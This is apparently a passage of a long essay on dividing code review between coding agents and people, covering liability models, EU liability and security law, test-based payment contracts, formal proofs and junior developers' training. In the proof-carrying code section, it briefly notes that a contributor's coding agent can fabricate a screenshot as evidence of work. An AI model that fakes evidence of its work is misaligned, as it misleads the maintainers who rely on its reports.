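The AI review is worth buying, and it is most useful when a careful person reviews the change afterward. If the human reviewer relaxes because the AI has already approved the change, the company can end up worse off than with either reviewer alone. Using both is better than human review alone only if she catches at least about 45% of what the AI missed. The experiment with 29 developers suggests that her attention will shift, but nobody seems to have measured whether her catch rate would fall below that level.

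The company can reasonably skip human review for changes that could do less damage. An AI review leaves fewer errors to find, so an hour of human review after it pays for itself only if an error would cost at least about $1,250, up from $830 without the AI review. That threshold could be as high as about $1,900 if the AI mainly found errors that the person would have found anyway. Errors in most changes at most companies may well cost less than these amounts. An error in the refund code would cost more, so an AI reviewer's approval is a poor reason to skip human review of that code.

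A company can measure how independent its reviewers are by planting known errors in copies of old changes, having the AI and a person review them separately, and recording which errors each one misses. Suppose it plants 50 errors, and the AI and the person each miss 15, including 10 that both miss. Each catches 70% of the errors, but both miss the same 20%, and the correlation between their misses is about 0.52. The person catches only five of the 15 errors that the AI misses.

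## Who should pay for errors that no one caught

Some errors get past every check, even at a company that buys the right amount of checking. When the refund code wrongly turns down a buyer in Los Angeles, the price of her ticket could fall on her, the ticket company or the provider of the coding agent.

### Checking, answering for a change and paying damages

Being "responsible" for code can mean checking it, answering for it at work, or paying damages if it fails. For example, a developer might check refund code by testing it. If the code fails, she may have to explain the failure to her manager and repair it, but her employer usually pays damages to the buyer.

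Damages still affect how much checking gets done. Suppose a serious error causes a $2,000 loss, of which $1,500 is refunds that buyers should have received and $500 is complaints and repairs. An hour of review costs $100 and finds such an error 12% of the time. If the buyers can't get their money back, an error costs the company only $500, so the hour saves it $60 on average and the company skips the review. If the company has to repay the buyers, the hour saves $240 and is worth paying for. The company then also has a reason to make the developer care about errors, since she bears little of the loss herself.

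This is the usual argument for putting a loss on the cheapest cost avoider. But both the company and the provider can reduce this loss, the company by checking the code and the provider by making the agent more accurate. Moving the loss to one of them gives that party more reason to take care and the other less.

### A model of the provider and its customer

De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, work through this conflict mathematically. In their model, a company uses a provider's AI to decide whether to do something risky that might harm third parties. For the ticket company, that could be releasing a new feature. Events happen in this order:

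1. Chance determines whether the risky action would turn out badly, which has probability *q*.
2. The provider invests in the accuracy of its AI, which nobody else can observe, and sets a price.
3. The company decides whether to buy the AI. If it does, it gets a recommendation and decides whether to spend *k* on checking it.
4. The company goes ahead or plays safe.

Going ahead is worth *V* to the company. If things turn out badly, third parties lose *H*, which is more than *V*, and the company suffers uncompensated damage *d* to its reputation. The AI is reliable with probability *p* (its accuracy). Otherwise it hallucinates, and its recommendation is no better than a coin toss. A check exposes a hallucination with probability *m*. When it does, the company learns that the recommendation is worthless, but not what it should have done.

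Suppose *q* = 0.3, *V* = 10, *H* = 50, *m* = 0.7 and *d* = 0. Without a useful recommendation, going ahead would gain the company 10 and cost other people 15 on average, so it would be better to play safe. Now suppose the company has bought the AI, which recommends going ahead. If the company is liable for the harm, then

value of a check = *m* × *U* × (*qH* − *V*),

where *U* is the chance that a favourable recommendation is a hallucination. It equals (1 − *p*) / [(1 − *q*)(1 + *p*) + *q*(1 − *p*)].

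| Accuracy | Chance that a check exposes a hallucination | Value of a check if the company is liable | Value if the provider is liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10.6% | 0.53 | 0 |
| 95% | 2.5% | 0.13 | 0 |

A liable company saves 5 for each hallucination it exposes, because it avoids an expected payment of 15 but gives up 10 by playing safe. That is before subtracting *k*, the cost of the check. If *k* is 0.3, the company checks at 80% accuracy but not at 95%, which is sensible because hallucinations at 95% are too rare to be worth looking for.

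If the provider is liable, a check is worth nothing to the company, because even if it found a hallucination, it would still want to go ahead and collect its 10. If a court could learn of the discovery and make the company pay after all, the company would prefer not to check.

### Why it may still be better to make the provider pay

But if the company pays for all the harm, the provider invests nothing in accuracy, because the company can't observe accuracy and won't pay extra for improvements it can't confirm. The AI is then only as accurate as freely available research makes it.

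If the provider pays and the company doesn't check, each extra percentage point of accuracy saves the provider 0.075 in expected damages, which gives it a reason to invest in accuracy. If the company does check, the saving falls to 0.0225, because the check would have caught 70% of the hallucinations anyway.

De Chiara and colleagues show that this conflict disappears if everyone can observe accuracy. Customers will then pay more for a better AI, and making the provider liable gives both parties the right incentives. So the case for provider liability depends heavily on how much customers can find out about accuracy. They can learn something from public benchmarks, but the ticket company needs to know how an agent performs on its own code.

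The paper's first four propositions describe what follows when accuracy is hidden.

Proposition 1 covers companies that have a lot of reputation to lose. Making the provider liable distorts these companies' choices. A company may check too little because someone else pays for the harm. It may also check too much, by relying on a mediocre AI and checking its recommendations when a fully liable company would have chosen the safe option. Or it may avoid an AI worth using because it knows it won't check the recommendations and fears the embarrassment. When reputation hardly matters, as in the example, the company checks too little and takes too much risk.

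Proposition 2 compares the two rules by total profits, which also measure social welfare if victims get full compensation. Making the company liable can be strictly better only if checking is worth its cost and the freely available technology is moderately accurate. The company takes the safe option when the AI is very poor. When the AI is very good, the company stops checking, so there is no checking to encourage, and making the provider liable still leads to a more accurate AI. The best rule may change as the technology improves.

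Proposition 3 shows that improvements can backfire. When a company gets better at checking, the provider's expected damages fall, so the provider may invest too little. A company that becomes more worried about its reputation may refuse to rely on the AI unless it is very accurate, and the provider may then give up on improving it. A more accurate baseline can also end useful checking.

For example, suppose the provider is liable, the company has a reputation worth 40 to lose, and a check costs 0.3. At 70% accuracy, a check saves the company about 0.33, so it checks. At 75%, a check would save it only 0.27, so it stops, although the check would have saved the company, the provider and the third parties about 2.3 in total. Even though the AI has improved, the average total gain from using it falls from about 3.9 to 3.1, leaving aside what the provider spends on accuracy. If the company had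 been liable, it would have kept checking until accuracy passed 96%.

Proposition 4 adds a compromise: the company pays unless it checked the code, in which case the provider pays. If courts can verify that a check took place, always making the company pay is strictly best only when the conditions in Proposition 2 hold, reputation matters little, and courts cannot see what the check found.

The compromise leads to too much checking. In the original example at 80% accuracy, a check would free the company from about 2.27 in expected damages, so the company would pay 2 for a check that is worth at most 0.53 to society. If no court could see the result, the company could also ignore it.

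The model helps explain how these incentives interact, but De Chiara and colleagues don't test it on data. It also fits code imperfectly, because a company in the model that catches a hallucination can only rely on what it knew before, whereas a reviewer who spots the time-zone error can have it fixed and still release the feature. Checking code is therefore probably worth more than the model suggests.

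This matters most for changes that are worth releasing even without a recommendation. In the model, these changes are low-risk, and a company will release them on a favourable recommendation without checking it, whoever is liable. Provider liability then looks better because it improves accuracy without discouraging any checking. But if checks can lead to repairs, provider liability could discourage some useful checks.

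### Contracts that move the loss

One objection is that the legal rule may not matter much, because the company and the provider can agree on a different one. If the law makes the company pay but the provider has promised to reimburse it, the provider bears the loss.

De Chiara and colleagues leave such agreements out of their model. They doubt the two parties could easily write one that depends on whether the company checked, and note that the law often forbids businesses from limiting their product liability by contract.

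Providers use contracts to influence who checks and who pays. Some AI developers publish disclaimers in which they acknowledge that their models are imperfect and urge users to verify the output. De Chiara and colleagues think these disclaimers may reduce the developer's legal responsibility. A provider that publishes one expects the ticket company to check the code, even if the company has no one who can.

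In 2023, Microsoft took on more responsibility for one risk by promising to protect paying customers if someone sued them for copyright infringement over material its AI had generated. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that a promise like this attracts customers and gives Microsoft a reason to prevent infringement, since it will have to pay for failures. A promise to cover another party's losses is called an indemnity. Because this one covers only copyright claims, it would not help the ticket company when a buyer complains about her refund.

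A limit on the amount can matter just as much. Suppose the provider promises to reimburse the company for coding errors, but only up to the $10,000 a year it charges in fees. The company's agents produce about 12 serious errors a week. Even if checking catches nine of them, the remaining three cost $2,000 each, so the company reaches the limit in the second week. For the rest of the year, the promise gives the provider no reason to prevent errors.

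### When the liable party can't pay

Making a company liable also does little good if it has no money. De Chiara and colleagues assume that both parties can pay for all the harm, and acknowledge that the best rule would change if one of them couldn't.

Suppose the company in the original example can pay at most 20. If it goes ahead on a worthless recommendation, it expects to pay 6, which is less than the 10 it gains. It would go ahead even after finding a hallucination, so it gains nothing by checking. It would have a reason to check only if it could pay more than about 33.

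Splitting the loss can have the same effect. If the company and the provider each pay half, the company's share of the expected harm is 7.5, still less than the 10 that checking costs. The company will check only if it bears more than two-thirds of the loss, but the more it bears, the less reason the provider has to invest. De Chiara and colleagues discuss an earlier model by Hay and Spier, in which it can help to make the manufacturer pay whatever its customers can't. Customers then still have some reason to be careful, and victims are compensated.

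### When courts can't tell who checked

The compromise in Proposition 4 is appealing because it rewards a company for checking. But a court would have to decide whether the company had really checked, and sometimes what it had found. De Chiara and colleagues warn that litigation could be unreasonably expensive.

This would be especially difficult for code because few developers log what their agents do, and a log is as easy to pad for a court as for an employer's auditor. A rule that always makes the company pay, or always the provider, is less precise but doesn't depend on this evidence.

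### Paying the provider only if tests pass

A customer can also give the provider a reason to do good work before anyone gets hurt, by tying payment to test results. Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026) examine such contracts in *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, out of concern that a provider could secretly run a cheaper model than the one the customer wants.

Saig and colleagues use results for six OpenAI models on 500 coding tasks from SWE-bench. GPT-5 solved 65% of the tasks and GPT-5 mini 59.8%, but GPT-5 cost nearly eight times as much to run. A provider paid the same fee for either model would be tempted to use the cheaper one.

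In the main version of their contract, the customer runs two tests and then uses the results to decide whether to run eight more. Each test's chance of passing equals the model's success rate, regardless of how the other tests turn out.

The study's figures illustrate why the extra tests help. In its cost units, GPT-5 costs about 140 and GPT-5 mini about 18. Suppose the customer runs only two tests and pays if both pass. GPT-5 passes both 42% of the time and GPT-5 mini 36%. Because these rates are so close, the payment has to be about 1,890 to make GPT-5 worth using, and the customer pays about 797 on average. If the customer runs ten tests and pays only when all of them pass, GPT-5 is more than twice as likely as GPT-5 mini to earn the payment, and the average payment falls to 216.

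Here is the customer's total cost if each test costs 50, an invented price:

| Tests | Average payment to provider | Average cost of tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 797 | 100 | 897 |
| Always ten | 216 | 500 | 716 |
| Two, then eight more if both pass | 216 | 269 | 485 |

The last contract is the cheapest because the customer doesn't run eight tests on work that has already failed. Saig and colleagues call this an adaptive contract. Like Meta's risk routing, it uses an inexpensive check to decide where to spend more.

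Saig and colleagues find that as tests become more expensive, the best contract has the customer run the eight extra tests only if both of the first two fail, and eventually not at all. Running the extra tests only after two failures is a strange way to pay for software because, on the figures above, the provider would be paid only if it failed the first two tests and passed the next eight. The first two both fail only 12% of the time, so the customer runs fewer extra tests, but a real provider could fail the first two on purpose.

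Few businesses would accept even the more sensible contract, because GPT-5 would pass all ten tests only about once in 74 attempts, and the provider would receive roughly 16,000 when it did and nothing otherwise. Saig and colleagues identify a similar problem with random inspections. In theory, a customer could inspect ever less often while promising ever larger payments, until inspection cost almost nothing. They rule this out in one version by letting an inspection reduce the payment but never increase it. This is closer to an ordinary contract, in which a customer withholds money after finding a fault.

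Payment by test result is only as good as the tests, so the customer should write them itself instead of leaving them to the agent. Even then, the customer may pay in full for changes that a maintainer would reject. The contract also doesn't help the buyer in Los Angeles, who needs someone to pay her back.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) updates the rules on compensation for people harmed by defective products. It covers products that businesses place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed the date from 9 December.

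The directive imposes strict liability, so the injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. Software now counts as a product. According to the directive's introductory recitals, reproduced on the legal site Lexaris, this includes software supplied over the internet, and the law should treat providers of AI systems as manufacturers.

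Even so, the directive probably wouldn't help with a wrongly refused refund. It covers death and personal injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that people don't use for professional purposes, but not purely financial losses. The buyer would have to rely on her contract with the ticket company or on other national law, which the directive leaves in place. The EU also planned an AI Liability Directive but withdrew it. According to De Chiara and colleagues, it would have presumed companies using AI to be at fault for a broad range of damage.

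Suppose instead that the company's phone app contains AI-written code that deletes a buyer's family photos. She could claim compensation from the ticket company, because it is the app's manufacturer. The company couldn't avoid liability by showing that a careful person had reviewed the code. Proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time would be a defense, but that would be hard to argue about an ordinary bug.

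So the directive gives the company a reason to check because checking prevents harm, not because it provides an excuse. This is closer to the simple liability rules in De Chiara and colleagues' model than to their compromise, and it avoids rewarding companies for checking just for show. Records still matter, because a court will presume that a product was defective if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence when required. The court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the buyer shows that her claim is likely true.

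It is less clear whether the buyer could also claim from the provider of the coding agent. The directive makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable alongside the manufacturer of the whole product. If the app uses the provider's model to answer customers' questions, the model looks like a component. A coding agent that writes the app without becoming part of it is harder to classify, especially since the recitals say that mere source code is not a product. Courts will probably have to settle this.

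If both are liable, the buyer can claim the full amount from either one. The one that pays may then try to recover some of it from the other under national law. Neither can use a contract to limit what it owes the buyer.

This partly answers the objection about contracts. Businesses can still agree on which of them will ultimately bear a loss, and the directive expressly lets a manufacturer give up its right to recover money from a small company that supplied defective software. But the victim gets paid either way, so a ticket company that accepts a low limit on its provider's liability may have to compensate the buyer in full and recover very little from the provider.

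### Security duties that apply before anyone is harmed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), known as the Cyber Resilience Act, sets security requirements for hardware and software that businesses supply in the EU. It requires manufacturers to develop products securely and deal with vulnerabilities throughout the product's life, whether or not anyone claims damages. These duties are useful when the people harmed can't trace an attack to a particular flaw, or when the manufacturer couldn't afford to compensate them.

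The Act takes effect in stages. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page lists these dates:

- **11 June 2026:** the rules on the bodies that assess whether products comply.
- **11 September 2026:** the duty to report vulnerabilities and incidents.
- **11 December 2027:** the rest of the Act.

The reporting duty is therefore already in force, and Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) describes it as a 24-hour obligation. A company that releases AI-written code it doesn't understand may struggle to work out within a day what an attacker has exploited, which is another reason to employ someone who knows the code.

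Whether the Act applies depends on how the ticket company reaches its customers. A website that doesn't support a device or installed software is outside its scope. The Act does cover a phone app, along with any server software that the company has built and the app needs to work. If buyers in the EU request refunds through the app, the Act probably covers the refund code. But because the Act is about security, it would be relevant to the flaw that lets a buyer claim someone else's refund by changing an order number, and wouldn't normally apply to the time-zone error.

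The EU's AI Act has changed slightly since it passed. The Council of the European Union's *Legislative Acts and Other Instruments* (2025) contains a correction that widens an exemption from fines but leaves the main duties unchanged. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation aligning AI Act cybersecurity requirement* reports that a provision linking the AI Act to the Cyber Resilience Act began to apply on 2 August 2026. The Commission also published more than 80 pages of guidance in July. The guidance isn't binding, but Jones Day expects the authorities that enforce the AI Act to consult it.

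### Who pays for errors in open-source code

Under either law, the volunteer who maintains the time-conversion library normally wouldn't have to pay for a mistake, and neither would the stranger who sent her an AI-written change without reading it. The product liability directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. The Cyber Resilience Act covers open-source software only if someone supplies it commercially, and it doesn't apply to people who contribute code to projects they aren't responsible for.

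The ticket company has no such protection when it builds the library into an app it supplies commercially. Under the directive, a manufacturer is liable for damage caused by a defective component it chose to include. If the library corrupts a buyer's personal data, the company pays and can't expect to recover the money from the volunteer under this directive.

It makes sense for the company to bear the loss, because it earns money from the product, knows how it uses the library, and can test the two together. It could also pay the maintainer to review changes more carefully. But the law doesn't require this, and if a hundred companies depend on the same library, each may wait for another to pay.

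Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the maintainer's legal duties depend on whether her activity is commercial, which can be hard to judge. Accepting donations doesn't make it commercial if she doesn't intend to make a profit. She may be acting commercially if she charges more than her costs for technical support or uses the library to sell another service. Open Source For You's *EU Clarifies CRA Rules For Non Commercial Open Source* reports that the July guidance also counts paid enterprise editions as commercial. A maintainer who starts selling one to pay for her reviewing time could take on legal duties she didn't have as a volunteer.

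The Act has lighter rules for "open-source software stewards" than for manufacturers. Stewards are organisations, such as some foundations, that give sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use and play a main role in keeping it viable. The lighter rules make sense because a foundation that helps dozens of projects may know little about how any particular company uses them.

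### A less certain position in the United States

In the United States, AI providers can argue that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects them from liability, an argument that would be hard to make under the EU directive. Section 230 shields online platforms from liability for content that other people supply. De Chiara and colleagues, citing a 2023 Congressional Research Service report, say it is unclear whether this also protects providers of generative AI systems.

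A provider could point out that its model learned from other people's writing. Someone harmed by a hallucination could reply that the model produced the false statement itself, so the provider is responsible for it. The second argument seems stronger for new code, since an agent that writes code with a faulty refund deadline isn't just repeating what someone else wrote.

Even if a court accepted the provider's argument, that might not help the ticket company. The buyer would complain that the company broke its promise to give refunds up to 48 hours before the show, and the company made that promise regardless of who wrote the code. The company would then bear the loss alone, unless its contract with the provider said otherwise. In the model, that would give the company a good reason to check the agent's work, but the provider would have little reason to improve it beyond the risk of losing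 customers.

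## What would change the division of checking

The ticket company's division of checking depends on how often coding agents make errors, what a check costs each party, how many people can do the checking, and who pays when an error gets through. Any of these could change within a few years.

On the earlier figures, 20% of changes like the refund code contain a serious error, which costs the company $2,000. An hour of review costs $100 and catches 60% of errors, and reviewers have 20 hours a week for 60 changes. This table changes one thing at a time:

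| What changes | Effect | Who checks more | Who checks less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors fall from 20% to 5% of changes | An hour of review saves $60, less than it costs | Nobody | Reviewers |
| A $5 tool lets developers catch 80% of errors first | An hour of review afterwards saves $48 | Developers | Reviewers |
| A review takes half an hour instead of an hour | Reviewers cover 40 changes a week instead of 20 | Reviewers | Nobody |
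| Half the reviewers leave | Ten more changes a week go unreviewed, which adds $2,400 of expected loss | Developers and AI reviewers, if anyone | Reviewers |
| Buyers bear $1,500 of each $2,000 error | An hour of review saves the company $60 | Buyers, who find errors by using the product | Reviewers |

Cheaper checking can give reviewers more work or less, depending on whose checks become cheaper. The quantities also affect each other. For example, if reviewers became so scarce that an hour of their time cost $250, the company would stop paying for an hour of review that saves it $240.

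### Code that comes with a proof

Checking code would take users much less work if the code came with a mathematical proof that it was safe. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, showed how this could work for an operating system's kernel, the core program that controls the rest of the computer. They wanted to let outsiders install packet filters in the kernel. These small programs pick out the network data an application needs, but a faulty one could overwrite the kernel's memory.

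In their scheme, called proof-carrying code, the kernel's designer first publishes a safety policy that defines what outside code may do. After that:

1. The code's producer uses a set procedure to turn the code into a logical statement. If the statement is true, the code can never break the policy.
2. The producer finds a proof of the statement and attaches it to the code.
3. The user's machine works out the statement for itself, checks every step of the proof, and runs the code only if the proof is valid.

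For example, suppose the kernel keeps a table in which each program has a tag and a piece of data. A program may read both, but may change the data only when the tag isn't zero. If a program changes the data without checking the tag, its producer would have to prove that the change is allowed even when the tag is zero. No such proof is possible under the policy, so the producer has to fix the code.

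In *Proof-Carrying Code*, Necula reports that checking a packet filter's proof took one to three milliseconds, and the machine had to do it only once. A simple version of the proof checker takes only a couple of pages of code, so users have little code to trust. Tampering with the code or the proof either makes the check fail or leaves code that still obeys the policy.

Supplying a proof with the code moves most of the cost of checking to the producer. Suppose 1,000 companies use the volunteer's time-conversion library, and each would spend $100 to make sure a new version can't corrupt memory. If the volunteer could supply a proof for $500, and checking it cost each company a cent, the total would fall from $100,000 to $510. As with Barzel's oranges, one party measures the goods so that nobody else has to, but here the buyers don't need to trust the seller. However, the volunteer would be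 spending $500 to save other people nearly $100,000, and she might reasonably decline unless they paid her.

She could also ask strangers to attach proofs to their changes. A careless contributor's agent can fabricate a screenshot but not a proof that passes the check. In 1996 the requirement would have kept out nearly everyone, because proofs were hard to produce. Necula and Lee considered that difficulty one of the most serious obstacles to using their method widely.

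### AI can now write many of the proofs

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave AI models formal specifications and asked for code with a proof that it met them. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny (a programming language with a built-in verifier), 44% in Verus (a verifier for Rust) and 27% in Lean (a language for both programs and proofs).

Bursuc and colleagues also report that success on an older set of Dafny problems rose from 68% to 96% in a year. In those problems, a model gets a finished program and must restore the hints the verifier needs. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains that the 96% counts every problem that at least one model solved. The best single model solved about 89%, which is the fairer figure to compare with the 68%.

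Newer results are better. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026), AI agents proved every theorem in the VeriContest benchmark, typically in three minutes and for about a dollar each. At the ticket company, a dollar pays for 36 seconds of the reviewer's time. The researchers verify code for customers, so they stand to gain from a good result, but Lean's proof checker accepted every proof. They don't yet know how well the method works on customers' code, where somebody has to write the specifications from scratch.

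Larger software is harder to prove correct. *SeVerus* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark of 849 proof tasks from eight real Verus projects, of which the best agent solved more than 80%. But when *SeVerus* withheld some of the surrounding proof material, agents succeeded less often and cost more. An agent may therefore do much better when adding to a well-verified project than when starting with the ticket company's unproved code.

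*Vero* (2026), which tests agents on whole repositories, gives credit only when an agent proves every specification. A missing proof may mean that the agent failed to find one or that the code is wrong. For the same reason, a buyer should be careful with a product that is "95% proved", because the remaining 5% could contain all the errors.

The Lean project reports that a general-purpose AI translated the widely used compression library zlib into the Lean language and proved an important property of it (Lean, 2026). But *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) gives an example of code that AI could write but not yet prove correct, a 100,000-line compiler that Anthropic's agents produced in two weeks for under $20,000. De Moura created Lean, so he has a professional interest in people wanting proofs.

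### Someone still has to check the specification

The zlib proof establishes that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the same data, up to a size limit. That is valuable, but it would also be true of a program that left the data unchanged. The AI's version of zlib also passed the library's test suite, which covers things the theorem leaves out.

*Beyond Type-checking* (2026) separates the work into writing a specification, writing code that meets it, and proving that it does. Software can check the proof automatically, but researchers still don't have a good way to measure whether the specification describes what the user wanted.

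Suppose the ticket company's agent wrote the refund specification from its own code. The specification might require the request time to be at least 48 hours before the stored show time, without mentioning time zones. The agent could then prove that the code met the specification, but the buyer in Los Angeles would still be refused a refund.

This seems to be a common problem. *AfterVibe* (2026) cites research in which Dafny's verifier accepted specifications that often had the wrong meaning. It also cites evidence that running a specification on examples catches errors that AI judges miss. The ticket company's reviewer could try an example by checking what the specification requires for a buyer in Los Angeles 50 hours before a show.

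*Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes a GitHub project that has AI write both the specifications and the proofs with almost no human labour. The project produced more than 1,200 theorems about three codebases and found real bugs in a drone's autopilot. The bugs are the more impressive result because an engineer can confirm them, while the number of theorems means little unless somebody has decided that they are the right ones to prove.

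*Intent Formalization* (2026) argues that as people stop reviewing AI-written code, formal specifications become the only scalable way to check that it does what users want. If companies took this approach, much of the reviewer's work would move to the developer and her manager, who would have to state exactly what they meant by "48 hours before the show". The reviewer would read perhaps ten lines of rules instead of several hundred lines of code, but would still have to consider what the rules left out, such as buyers who transfer a ticket and then claim a refund.

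### Could the supply of skilled checkers shrink?

Reading those ten lines well takes experience. Catalini and colleagues worry that AI will reduce the number of people who have it, because juniors learn by doing the routine work that companies are now automating. They call this the Missing Junior Loop and model it as

change in experience = *δE*^*γ* (*P* + *σQ*)^(1 − *γ*) − *dX*,

where *X* is the existing stock of experience, *E* is time spent studying, *P* is time spent on routine work, and *Q* is time spent on simulated practice. The fidelity *σ* is 1 if simulated practice teaches as much as real work and 0 if it teaches nothing. A higher *γ* makes study matter more relative to practice, *δ* sets how fast people learn, and *d* is the rate at which experience fades or goes out of date.

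Suppose study and practice matter equally, so *γ* is 0.5, and coding agents cut juniors' routine work from 20 hours a week to five. With the same amount of study and no simulated practice, juniors gain experience half as fast, and the stock of experience eventually falls by half. If simulated practice is half as useful as real work, they need 30 hours of it a week to replace the 15 hours of real work they lost.

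In this equation, people learn nothing from checking, so a junior could spend all day finding errors in agents' code and gain no experience. That seems too pessimistic, since a reviewer who tracks down a time-zone bug will probably recognise the next one. The model is more convincing for juniors who approve code without reading it or who never get hired.

Some evidence suggests that companies are hiring fewer young developers. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites payroll data from Stanford's AI Index, in which employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20% after late 2022, while employment of older developers at the same firms grew by 6% to 12%. This is what the theory predicts, but the figures alone don't show that AI caused the decline.

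Even a company that expects a shortage may not train enough juniors. Suppose training one takes $30,000 of senior engineers' time, after which she is worth $50,000 more than her pay. If there is a 50% chance that another company hires her away before her employer benefits, her employer can expect only $25,000 back on its $30,000, so it doesn't train her. Software companies as a group would be better off if it did.

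### Do experts train their replacements?

Catalini and colleagues also think that experts who check AI's work help to automate the checking, which they call the Codifier's Curse. In their model, the knowledge available to AI grows through ordinary research and through the hours experts spend checking and steering. Each of those hours adds *β*, which measures how much of an expert's work the company's systems record.

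At the ticket company, the reviewer might correct the time-zone error and add a rule to the agent's instructions. The next refund change would then need less of her attention. She could refuse to write the rule, but another engineer who knows it would probably write it instead. This makes it hard for experts to protect their position by withholding what they know, even if they would all be better off if everyone did.

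*To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft about what AI had made possible for them. Developers described writing down their unspoken knowledge as context and standards for AI, but also learning new skills with AI's help. The survey supports the claim that experts codify what they know, but it doesn't show that they lose work as a result, because a reviewer who no longer has to explain time zones can spend that time on something nobody has written down yet.

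### What experiments say about learning with AI

In January 2026, Anthropic published a randomised trial with 52 mostly junior software engineers. They had to write two features using Trio, a Python library that was new to them, and half of them had an AI assistant that could write the code. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz without AI.

The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the group that coded by hand. The gap was largest on debugging questions, which is worrying because debugging is similar to checking code. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The engineers who coded by hand ran into more errors, and Anthropic thinks they learned from fixing them.

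How people used the assistant also seemed to matter:

| What participants did | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had AI write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% |
| Had AI do all the coding | 4 | 39% |
| Asked AI a question or two, then handed all the coding over to it | 4 | 35% |
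| Relied on AI to debug or verify code | 4 | 24% |

These groups are very small, and participants chose how to use the AI, so the more curious engineers may have scored well however they used it. Participants also took the quiz minutes after the task, so the trial shows that people can finish a task with AI without learning much from it, but it doesn't show how their skills change over several years. Anthropic sells a coding agent, so it had no obvious commercial reason to want this result.

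The wider evidence is less alarming. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined ten studies of programming students, with 1,069 participants in total. Students who had learned with AI scored 0.14 standard deviations higher in exams than those who hadn't, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. They scored 0.76 standard deviations higher when the exam allowed AI and 0.06 lower, which is close to no difference, when it didn't.

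On average, AI helped students who still had it in the exam and made little difference to those who didn't. The studies varied widely, so the average may hide large effects in both directions. Most also used older tools, and six of the ten weren't true experiments.

Using AI may harm students' memory of their code more than their exam results. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students with AI scored 89% on a coding task, and those without it scored 69%. But only 48% of the AI group could accurately recall a line of their code immediately afterwards, compared with 85% of the others. A developer who can't remember any of her code will probably struggle to answer a reviewer's questions.

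### Could AI train checkers faster?

Catalini answers his own warning by suggesting that AI could also speed up training. According to MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026), people could use AI as a "sandbox" for practice and perhaps compress years of experience into months. For example, an AI could plant a new time-zone error in code every morning and explain what a junior developer missed, so she wouldn't have to wait years to see enough real ones.

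The best evidence for this is encouraging but limited. *AI Cosmos* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 54 people learned programming with an ordinary chatbot, an AI teacher, or an AI practice system where they could write, run and debug code. The AI teacher and the practice system both withheld complete solutions. The practice-system group improved most, but every group used AI, so the trial doesn't show whether they learned more than they would have without AI.

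Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for competitive programming. Among the newer users who went on to ICPC, a programming contest that bans AI, those whose practice had come to look more AI-assisted tended to do better. Yao thinks this is because qualifying for ICPC screens out people who let AI do their practice for them. A company that wants good checkers could similarly let candidates learn with AI but test them without it.

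None of this tests whether AI will shrink the supply of experts. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that trials mostly study novices, while data on everyday AI use mostly come from people who already have skills. To settle the question, someone would have to follow junior developers for years and regularly test how many errors they can find unaided. Until then, it seems sensible for a company to have juniors debug some code themselves, even when an agent would be faster.

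### When better tools mean less checking, and when they don't

More accurate agents make each check less valuable, because there are fewer errors to find. But a company may respond by having agents write more code or by letting them do more on their own, such as releasing changes and paying refunds. An error could then affect thousands of buyers before anyone noticed.

If the first hour of review still catches 60% of errors and each further hour half of the rest, the company should buy this much:

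| Error rate | Loss per error | Changes per week | Hours worth buying per change | Total hours per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $2,000 | 60 | 1 | 60 |
| 5% | $2,000 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | $2,000 | 180 | 1 | 180 |
| 5% | $20,000 | 60 | 2 | 120 |

How much review each code change needs depends on the error rate multiplied by the loss per error. The first hour is worth paying for only if this expected loss is more than about $167. If agents become four times as accurate and nothing else changes, the company should stop reviewing these changes. If each error also becomes ten times as expensive, it should review each change twice as much as it did at the start. If the error rate only halves while the number of changes triples, the company should review each change as much as before, so total checking triples.

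Reviewers also find it harder to pay attention when errors are rare. Suppose a reviewer checks 20 changes a week and catches 60% of the errors. She finds two or three errors a week if 20% of changes contain one, but only about one every eight weeks if 1% do. She might reasonably start to skim, and then miss an error that matters. The company could plant known errors to give her something to find, or have her check only the riskiest changes, where real errors would be more common.

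### Signs that the division is changing

A warranty from a tool provider would be a good sign that errors had become rare or cheap to catch. A provider that covered every error in unreviewed changes like the refund code would need to charge at least $400 per change at today's assumed error rate, but only $10 if the rate fell to 0.5%. MIT Sloan's release predicts that software companies will start selling "liability-as-a-service", in which they do the work and also accept the risk. A warranty with a low limit or a long list of exclusions would be weak evidence that the code is reliable.

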